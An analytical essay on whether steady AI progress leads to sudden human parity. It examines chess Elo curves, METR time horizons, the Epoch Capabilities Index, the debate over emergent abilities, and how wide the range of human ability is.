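# Steady AI progress, sudden human parity and the supposed secret sauce of human intelligence

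## The argument from steady progress to sudden parity

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human parity means performing a stated task as well as a stated human reference, such as a novice, a median worker or the best living expert. Chess programs passed the best human players years ago, and Go programs followed. Language models (programs that produce text, computer code and answers to questions) now attempt a large part of intellectual work, which raises the question of parity there too. According to one argument, machines improve steadily for decades while people see little reason to worry because the machines are still worse than they are, and then within a few years the machines are better. People dispute whether this pattern carries over from board games to general intelligence.

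Andy Jones makes the argument in *Horses*, a five-minute talk he gave at a small workshop in summer 2025 and published that December. Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He tells three stories, each with the moral that progress was steady and equivalence was sudden.

The first is about engines. By his account, steam engines date from 1700 and improved by about 20% each decade for two hundred years, which compounds to a factor of about 38. Horses were unaffected for most of that time. The United States still had 25 million of them in 1920, but 90% disappeared between 1930 and 1950, though the real history of horses and tractors is more complicated than a five-minute talk can cover.

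The next example is chess, where each player has an Elo rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Jones says that computers have gained about 50 Elo points a year since 1985, which is also the first year in Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024). In 2000, he says, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. At 50 points a year, a reversal that large would take closer to fifteen years than ten, but steady progress would still produce it.

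The last story is about Jones's own job, a large part of which in 2024 was answering technical questions from new colleagues. He and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 of these a month. In December Claude became good enough to take some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month for what he estimates is a thousandth of his cost. According to Conffab's *Horses* (2025), his chart shows Claude's count rising sharply from October 2024 and passing the human count by early 2025.

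This evidence is weaker than the chess ratings. The figures come from inside the company that sells the system, and the talk gives no measure of how good the answers were, as some readers complained online. Most of Claude's 30,000 questions cannot have been taken from people, who had only 4,000 to lose. New staff presumably ask a machine things they would never have bothered a busy colleague with. The story supports only the narrower but still striking claim that people in one workplace lost most of their share of one real task in half a year. Jones says that answering questions was only part of his job.

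### What is improving, and on what scale

Readers also noticed that Jones's curves for engines and chess track how good the machines were, using playing strength for chess, but his curve for AI tracks spending. He said in 2025 that worldwide spending on AI data centres had been doubling steadily and had reached the equivalent of 2% of US economic output a year. A bigger budget does not by itself show that the machines got better. The reason for treating spending as a stand-in for ability lies in how language models are made.

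Developers start with an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces (words or parts of words). The model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of pieces. To predict well, the network has to pick up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

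This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* gives the example of an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter. A base model produces text that might plausibly follow the instruction, while a model with further training on instructions tries to write the verse. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for this training, where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

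A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers, which increases most when it writes out long chains of reasoning first. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, data and computing power while keeping the method broadly the same. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that use these quantities to predict a model's error at guessing text. Jones's spending curve is therefore relevant to ability if more money buys more compute and that compute makes models more able. Few people doubt that more money buys more compute.

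Ability itself is harder to graph. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks rank models tolerably well, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that they don't measure the size of the gaps between models. Someone who gets six questions out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. The essay compares two popular graphs of AI progress. One shows an index that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and it rises in a shallow straight line. The other shows the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate, and it rises exponentially. According to the essay, these are essentially the same graph with the vertical axis transformed.

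Jones's talk uses "steady" in two senses. Chess programs gain a fixed number of points each year, while steam engines gain a fixed percentage each decade. A fixed percentage gain looks like acceleration on a linear scale and like a straight line on a logarithmic one. Any claim that AI progress is steady therefore needs to specify the measure, because the same progress can be steady on one measure and not on another.

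### Four premises

Stated with some care, the argument has four premises.

1. Progress on some underlying measure is steady.
2. The human level is a narrow band on that measure.
3. Nothing in human intelligence lies beyond what machines can reproduce.
4. Progress continues until the machines have crossed the band.

The conclusion is that machines will go from clearly worse than people to clearly better within a short time, the crossover, after a long period in which they seemed to pose no challenge. Suppose a machine starts a distance *D* below the human band, which has width *W*, and gains *r* a year. The machine beats nobody for *D*/*r* years, and the crossover then takes *W*/*r* years. It feels sudden if *W* is small compared with *D*.

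The conclusion depends on all four premises. Without steady progress, parity might still arrive abruptly, but past improvement would not help predict it, and the examples of horses and chess ratings would be irrelevant. If the human band is wide, steadily improving machines overtake people one group at a time, over a period long enough for everyone to watch. If some part of human intelligence is out of reach for any machine, machines could improve forever but level off below the band. Even if a machine could in principle reach the band, it may fail to because the money, data or electricity runs out, or because the method is a dead end, meaning that it improves for a time but cannot reach the human level however far it is scaled. The third premise is about what is possible and the fourth is about what will happen, but people often defend one as if it established the other.

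In chess, how suddenly programs reached human parity depends on how wide a band of human skill is counted. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner at around 1000 Elo, a strong club player at 1800, Garry Kasparov at 2795 when he lost to the computer Deep Blue, and Magnus Carlsen's record at 2882, with the best programs now above 3600. At Jones's 50 points a year, a program would take about 38 years to climb from beginner to Carlsen's record, but less than two to get there from Kasparov's rating. The historical record fits the longer climb. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, finds that programs had entered the human range by 1957 at the latest and that the top machine rating passed the top human one in 2006. So parity came suddenly for grandmasters, as Jones said, but programs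 took about half a century to cross the range of chess players in general.

The third premise is also stronger than it needs to be. Parity concerns results, so a machine can reach it without reproducing anything that goes on in a human head. Chess programs, for example, match human results by searching through far more positions than any person could. The argument requires only that no task within its scope depends on something machines cannot have.

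### Quick crossovers and discontinuities

"Sudden" can also mean that the measure itself jumps, but the talk does not claim this. Suppose a machine starts at zero on some scale and gains 5 points a year, while human performance runs from 90 to 100. The machine is worse than every human for eighteen years, and by year twenty it is level with the best of them. The crossover takes only two years, even though the machine never gains more than 5 points in a year.

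Suppose instead that the machine's scores rise steadily to 50 points in year ten, then reach 90 in year eleven. The machine has made eight years' progress in one. This is a discontinuity, a jump far above the earlier trend. The two cases might feel much the same to people in the band. But anyone who plotted the scores could have predicted the date a decade ahead in the first case, while in the second they would have predicted a date years too late.

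Chess belongs with the first kind. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, measuring each in years of ordinary progress. It found no jump worth more than ten years. The one it singles out, in 2008, was worth four years and came after machines had already passed the best humans.

The engine example is less clear. One reader of Jones's talk objected that gradual gains in steam power never replaced the horse, and that a new invention, the internal combustion engine, did. Another answered that the internal combustion engine had itself taken most of a century to become practical. They can both be right, because the premise is about steady progress on a measure, which can continue when one method replaces another. The change of engines was a discontinuity only if the power a farmer could buy for a dollar jumped instead of rising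 at its old rate. AI progress could likewise stay steady through a change of method. A third reader thought that scaling alone would probably prove a dead end but still expected machines to pass people "all at once", because progress would continue by some other route, unless human brains turned out to have some secret sauce.

### Four things people mean by secret sauce

In this debate, a "secret sauce" is a supposed single ingredient that gives human intelligence its power. People use the phrase for at least four different ideas, which have different consequences for the argument.

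The first is a missing trick, a fairly simple ingredient that researchers have not yet found and that would make everything else work. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page of research notes, suggests that if intelligence is simple, such a trick must exist. If intelligence is complicated, there might still be one last component without which nothing works, or everything might just improve gradually. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives a reason to doubt the trick. The human genome holds a few billion bits of information, which the essay loosely treats as billions of design decisions, most of them ruthlessly optimized by evolution. Even without the junk and the instructions for the rest of the body, the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of these decisions. This suggests that the brain has a great many ingredients, but the argument is weaker than it looks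 because the number of decisions doesn't show how many matter for intelligence, and a few might account for most of it.

The second idea, that human thought contains something no computation can reproduce, contradicts the third premise outright. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that brains are enormously complicated machines, with hundreds of trillions of synapses, and that our ignorance of how the parts work is no sign that they run on magic. It adds that even if some aspect of biological reasoning were very hard to build, machines might do the same work in another way. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* likewise holds that intelligence does not necessarily require biological computation. The point that machines might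 do the work another way is more useful here, because it does not depend on what brains are.

These two ideas share a name but lead to opposite forecasts. Someone who believes in a missing trick should expect parity to arrive suddenly, perhaps more suddenly than Jones expects, since finding the trick would produce a discontinuity. But if the missing element is uncomputable, they should expect AI never to reach parity on tasks that need it. The claim that humans have a secret sauce can therefore be a reason for alarm or calm, and an argument that refutes one version may not refute the other.

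A third candidate is consciousness. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reports that the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and language models to a really great corkscrew. Nobody is sure how the brain's separate tools combine into one coherent self, and one hypothesis is that consciousness is the common ground. To judge what this means for parity, we would also need to know whether any human performance depends on being conscious and whether a machine could be conscious. If no human performance depends on it, consciousness could be uniquely human and machines would still cross the band of human performance.

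The last and most modest idea is that present methods may lack some ability that people have and that developers could add. Chace, in *The road to superintelligence*, lists 21 capabilities and features that humans have and machines lack, starting with conscious experience. He expects superintelligence to be at hand, or very nearly, once machines have them all. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* concentrates on learning on the job. It argues that if models could soon pick up skills as a human employee does, there would be little point in training them to use browsers and spreadsheets beforehand, yet the laboratories are paying for that training. The essay describes itself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term, a natural position for someone who thinks that an ability is missing but can be found.

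A missing ability leaves the timing uncertain. If developers supply it bit by bit, progress may stay steady. If it takes a breakthrough, the effect is much like that of the missing trick. One sceptic in the discussion of Jones's talk held roughly this second view. The sceptic pointed out that chess is a closed domain, and argued that a machine would need to be far more general than a chess program to take over a new employee's whole job. It would have to adapt to new tasks and reason about unfamiliar subjects as people do, which the sceptic thought would require a new kind of architecture. The sceptic agreed with Jones that machines would then overtake people suddenly, but expected no steady approach to that moment and thought it could come in one year, in fifty, or never.

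## How steady gains on one measure become sudden changes on another

A chess program can gain strength at an even rate for decades while its results against people barely move, and then start winning nearly everything. This follows from the formula behind the ratings. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's (*d* is negative for the weaker player), then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

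where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 50% each, and a lead of 200 points is worth just under 76%, as Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The formula traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest when the players are level and almost flat when one of them is much stronger. The table applies it to a program that gains 50 points a year, the rate Jones gives, against a person whose rating never changes.

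| Time | Rating difference | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years before parity | −1,500 | 0.02% |
| 20 years before | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
| Parity | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 years after | +500 | 95% |

The program's score rises by about five percentage points over the first twenty years in the table and by about ninety over the next twenty. Someone who followed only the results would think the program had made a breakthrough around the middle, when it had improved at the same rate throughout.

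### How long the grandmasters had

Jones's own chess numbers don't quite fit this curve. Solving the formula for *d* gives a deficit of about 382 points for an expected score of 10% and a lead of 382 for a score of 90%. A program therefore has to gain about 763 points to turn one into the other, which takes about fifteen years at 50 points a year. In ten years it gains 500 points, enough to go from 19% to 81% at most. (Jones actually speaks of winning 90% of games, which would take an even larger gap, since some games are drawn.)

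Historical ratings allow a more direct check of Jones's 90% figure. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose list AI Impacts used to look for jumps, rated the best program on standard hardware at 2607 at the end of 2000. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster, and a grandmaster with exactly that rating could expect to score about 35% against the program, far below Jones's figure. Grandmasters also fell well short of 90% in a July 2000 tournament, where the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against some of the strongest in the world.

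On the same list, the 2500-rated grandmaster could last expect to score about 90% against the best program in 1991, when that program was rated 2127. The expected score fell to about 10% in 2006, when the best program was rated 2902, so the change took fifteen years, as the formula predicts. Jones's figure of ten years does fit a much stronger player with Garry Kasparov's peak rating of 2851, who would have gone from 90% in 1998 to 10% in 2008. But progress over that period was unusually unsteady. The best rating rose by 303 points in 2008 alone, and AI Impacts suspects that new hardware on the list caused part of that jump.

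None of this affects Jones's main point that a straight line in ratings produces an S-shaped curve in results, but it weakens the impression that crossovers keep getting shorter. In the talk, the crossover took decades for horses, years for chess masters and six months for Jones. If it took fifteen years for an ordinary grandmaster, that is not much less than the two decades Jones gives for horses, and only his own case looks fast.

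Faster computers alone would not have produced the straight line in ratings. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, repeatedly played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. Halving the time lowered the program's rating by 14 Elo points when it started with the most thinking time, and by 335 when it started with the least. A fixed program therefore gains less and less from each doubling of computer speed. The exact numbers are specific to Stockfish, and a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, gave a rather different curve. Because programmers kept replacing old programs with better ones, the best ratings on the Swedish list still rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020, although the gain per doubling of computing power was far from steady.

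### When one mistake ruins the task

Most work isn't a contest against an opponent, so Elo doesn't directly apply, but something similar happens whenever a task has many steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. For 100 steps, that is 5% at *p* = 0.97, 37% at *p* = 0.99 and 90% at *p* = 0.999. Improving each step by less than three percentage points takes the machine from nearly useless to fairly dependable.

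*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same calculation to find how long a task the machine can complete at a given success rate. For a success rate of 50%, the answer is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, or about 23 steps at *p* = 0.97, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the task length. For the length to double every year, starting from a single step, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71% in the first year, but only from 96% to 98% in the fifth. Progress would therefore appear to slow on a plot of accuracy per step, even though task length was growing exponentially.

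The model assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the machine never corrects them. Each of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, a machine could average 99% per step by getting 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. It would complete about 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% under the simple formula, because its errors are concentrated in the harder half.

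Self-correction makes an even bigger difference. If a machine with 99% accuracy fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A machine could thus become reliable without getting better at the individual steps. In the *Illusion* experiments, the accuracy of language models did change over the course of a long task.

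Evidence on longer tasks comes mainly from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life, and its time horizon at 80% success would be about a third of its horizon at 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a wider gap, with 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk would imply.

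Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later view that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, but argues that the data cannot show this. If some tasks are harder for the agent than others, as in the 53% example, a graph of success against length makes the risk appear to fall even when it stays constant within every task. Running the same agent on the same task many times would distinguish between the two explanations.

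*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) claims instead that the risk rises with each step. Its projections are hard to believe, because they start from 61% reliability per step and reach 42% success over eight steps, while multiplying the eight reliabilities gives about 2%.

The *p*^*n* calculation shows why small, regular improvements in reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a machine can finish, but it isn't a sound way to predict how well a real agent will do on a month-long project.

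### The dispute over emergent abilities

A marking scheme can unintentionally create such a chain. If a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only when every digit is right, a model with 60% accuracy per digit scores 0.6%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%.

This effect was at the centre of a dispute about language models that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. Most of its many examples came from benchmarks on which models scored at or near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply. Arithmetic was one of the clearest examples. The worrying implication was that nobody could predict the next such ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

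Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sharp rise became smooth. They also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose by applying strict scoring rules to small image-processing networks, which nobody had thought had such abilities.

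Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that marking long answers as either right or wrong can disguise gradual improvement, but they pointed out that some of the jumps appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. Wei later added that people often want an exact answer. This is a fair point about arithmetic, since a sum with one wrong digit is of little use to an accountant, even if the model is improving steadily.

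In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues later plotted benchmark results against each model's error at predicting text. On several benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The threshold remained under gentler scoring, based on the probability each model gave to the correct answer.

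Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found another reason why benchmark scores are hard to predict. A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how much probability it assigns to the listed wrong answers, which can't be predicted precisely from the probability it assigns to the right one.

The mirage argument therefore explains a large share of the early examples but not all of them. Even where it works, an employer who wants a finished piece of work is applying a harsh scoring rule, and will see a sudden jump where a researcher with a more sensitive measure could have followed steady progress. This helps forecasters somewhat, provided that somebody has found the sensitive measure beforehand.

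### One straight line and one exponential

Two measures now dominate discussion of AI progress in general. Epoch AI's index, called the Epoch Capabilities Index, treats a benchmark much as the Elo system treats a chess opponent. Every model has a capability *C*, every benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, most of which only some of the models have taken. The units are a matter of convention. Epoch originally gave GPT-5, a model from the company OpenAI, a score of 2.7, and now gives it 150.

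Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model of that name, from September 2026, a score of 167. The average gain is about 12 points a year, though Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

METR's time horizon starts from people. METR had skilled people do a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. The original study used 170 tasks, ranging from small everyday programming actions to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

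probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

On this measure GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least eight doublings in three years. The 2025 study found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, so requiring more reliability hardly changed the trend, although it made the horizons shorter. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates by others are nearer four months.

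METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). The formula suggests that this is because METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where success falls to one half in order to locate it, and few of its tasks lie beyond that point for a model that completes most of the longest ones.

The estimate then depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape, sometimes with odd results. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed some very short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. METR lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026 when it corrected its modelling.

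The straight line and the exponential are consistent. Both formulas are forms of the Elo formula, and in METR's version the logarithm of the horizon, *h*, corresponds to capability. If that logarithm rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon multiplies by a fixed factor each year. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% of the total score has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### Whether capability has a natural scale

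Some critics think there is no fact about which of the two graphs has the right shape, because benchmarks only rank models and general capability has no natural unit. Chess doesn't have this problem, since being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning at it.

Treating minutes of time horizon as units of capability leads to strange conclusions. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6 had 719. Measured in minutes, that single update would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it added 1.3 doublings, which seems more plausible for a new version of a product.

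The study of people also gives some support for using the logarithm. People take far longer as tasks get harder, so a problem a mathematician solves in an hour might take an amateur months of study. Part of the exponential growth in time horizons may therefore reflect how people slow down on hard tasks. But employers pay for labour by the hour, and a machine that can finish work that takes people twice as many hours could be worth about twice as much to them, at least if it does the work reliably.

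The faster progress since 2024 is open to the same doubt. It appears in both measures, but both could contain the same distortion. Around that time, researchers published many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and long reasoning, just as developers began training models specifically to reason. Meanwhile, the best models METR tested could already do the shortest tasks, so longer ones increasingly determined their results. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so a small difference between two models produces a larger difference in their scores on it. Models improving at a constant rate would then appear to improve faster as the tasks got longer. This is a possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole acceleration.

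The missing scale weakens the argument about human parity less than one might expect. If a machine passes novices in some year and the best experts four years later, it does so on every scale that ranks performances in the same order. Stretching the vertical axis changes how dramatic the machine's progress looks, but not the dates when it overtakes people. The choice of axis can still change forecasts of later dates, because a forecaster has to decide which line to extend.

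### An exponential or a series of S-curves

METR's data have produced a disagreement of this kind. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve instead of an exponential to METR's horizons for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The two curves look alike early on, but growth on an S-curve slows after an inflection point and eventually stops. METR had considered an S-curve and placed the inflection point far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

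Much of the difference between METR's line and the single S-curve comes from the scale each is fitted on. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling from two seconds to four counts as much as doubling from one hour to two. The S-curve minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so GPT-2's few seconds have practically no influence and the newest models determine the shape. Ge and colleagues report a much smaller error for their curve than for METR's (27 against 340), but they measured both errors on the unlogged horizon, which favours the curve fitted to it. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

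Their more interesting proposal explains why growth might look exponential when no single technology grows that way. They treat a model's horizon as the product of the base model's ability and a boost from training it to reason, each following its own S-curve. Base models improve quickly and then level off, but by then reasoning has begun to improve, which keeps the horizon growing.

In a simplified version with *k* technologies, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number that have not yet levelled off. Growth is therefore fastest at the beginning and slows each time a technology levels off, so it can't accelerate the way METR's horizons appear to have done since 2024. Growth can accelerate in the version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, because that version includes reasoning as an extra boost that only the later models have.

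In the fitted version, the inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The curve follows METR's exponential closely until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and say that continued exponential growth is also plausible. With fifteen data points and more adjustable parameters than METR's line, the fit could hardly support a stronger claim.

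Later results already fit the single S-curve badly. The curve has its inflection point in June 2025, and an S-curve is at half its final height there, so its ceiling is twice the horizon it gives for that month. METR's January 2026 figures are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Even if the June value was as high as GPT-5's, the ceiling would be about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours the month the paper came out, and Mythos Preview passed sixteen soon afterwards. METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, and its estimates at this length are rough, but they would have to be very far off for a seven-hour ceiling to be right.

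The two-part model is harder to test because it predicts nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential up to July 2026. Both predictions seem to have been too low. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about six and a half hours by February 2026, a little over half of Opus 4.6's horizon. This counts against an early slowdown, though a steeper curve for reasoning could fit this result and still flatten later.

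The time horizon is little help in checking the forecasts after July, when they diverge, because METR's tasks are too easy for the strongest models. Epoch's index gives an indirect check. It has tended to rise in step with the logarithm of the horizon, so it should flatten too if horizons plateau. The index rose 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of the trend since 2024. But Astra came out only two months after the forecasts diverged, which is early to rule out a plateau.

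Ge and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no further breakthrough as large as reasoning, and leave others to judge whether one is likely. METR's exponential rests on the opposite, unstated assumption that new methods will keep arriving in time to replace the old ones, as they did in computer chess.

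## How wide the human range is and how long machines take to cross it

Steady progress carries AI past humans suddenly only if the least and most able people are close together on the scale that is improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the best-known case that they are in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because we only deal socially with other humans. On a scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are almost touching, with a lot of room above them.

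Yudkowsky's reason was that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He supposed that only minor genetic differences, which he compared to engine tweaks, set them apart, and he thought the village idiot's brain differed far more in design from a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, telling Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

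The essay is mostly about how much room there is above Einstein, and it gives no dates. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), by Scott Alexander, who had once found the argument convincing, describes the forecast that people draw from it. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the day after. This forecast needs the extra assumption that a small difference in brain design takes little engineering to cross.

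Measurements of people don't settle how wide the range is. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared roughly the best and worst performers in a thousand on many abilities, including running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives examples of wider gaps. Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100, though easier questions would have shown a smaller gap between the same people.

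A ratio between two people also doesn't show how far either of them is from a chimpanzee. One experiment from the 1960s tested several species on the same problem, picking the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The children needed 622 more trials than the best group and 710 fewer than the monkeys, so the human range is narrower than the gap between children and monkeys when measured by subtraction. It is wider when measured by division, because the best group learned more than five times as fast as the children, who learned only about twice as fast as the monkeys. Small children are also a strange choice for the bottom of the human range.

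### Why similar brains can perform so differently

Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that AI should therefore pass through the human range quickly. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can drive at a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car, which is still slower than any of them. Since the rocket cars are so similar, the owner concludes that once the home-made car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be going very fast.

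Somebody who knows the design can fix a rocket car that crawls because of a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, since it already contains nearly all the design work that goes into a fast car. Grace estimates that the home-made car, which contains none of that work, would take two centuries to become as fast.

The cleverest people may likewise have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. Grace gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so the population always carries some and people vary in ability. This would be true whether improving on the human design was easy or almost impossible, so we can't use the variation to judge how hard it is. She allows an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation happened to be closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent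 human.

Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people years ago, and nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people. One reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, because similar structure is not enough to produce similar abilities.

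The same reader asked whether computers might also go quickly from bad copies of a design to good ones. Grace thought this unlikely. A damaged copy of a good design can be repaired quickly, but the leading AI system is by definition the best design anyone has managed, and it would be strange if developers had left it full of faults they could easily fix. This answer looks less secure than it did in 2015, because developers have since got much more out of existing base models by training them to reason, which is at least somewhat like repairing a damaged copy of a good design.

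Grace's reply defeats the argument from similar brains, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide. A machine might still cross that range quickly for some other reason. The better evidence is how long machines have taken to cross it.

### Decades in games, three years in images

In 2020 AI Impacts published estimates of how long machines took to cross the human range on several tasks. The table gives five of them, along with the time machines spent below that range.

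| Task | Bottom of the human range | Top human reference | Years below the range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best player, 2006 | About 0 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 and before 1961 | World champion, 1994 | About 4, under 10 | About 38, over 33 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 0 | About 20 |
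| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | Over 14 | 3 |

The end point of the chess figure, a rating of 2902 on the Swedish list for 2006, is reliable, but the starting point is doubtful. The rating of about 800 in 1957 comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source, and another unsourced diagram shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. If the 1957 figure is right, programs gained about 43 points a year over the whole crossing, a little less than Jones's 50.

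The early record is no better for Go. Grace (2020) explains in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, which means we have only informed guesses about when they passed beginners. The crossing ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By October, a new version was winning 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

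AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia and reports several discrepancies in it. The program Chinook took the world title in 1994 after six draws with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, so one can claim little more than that it was level with him that year.

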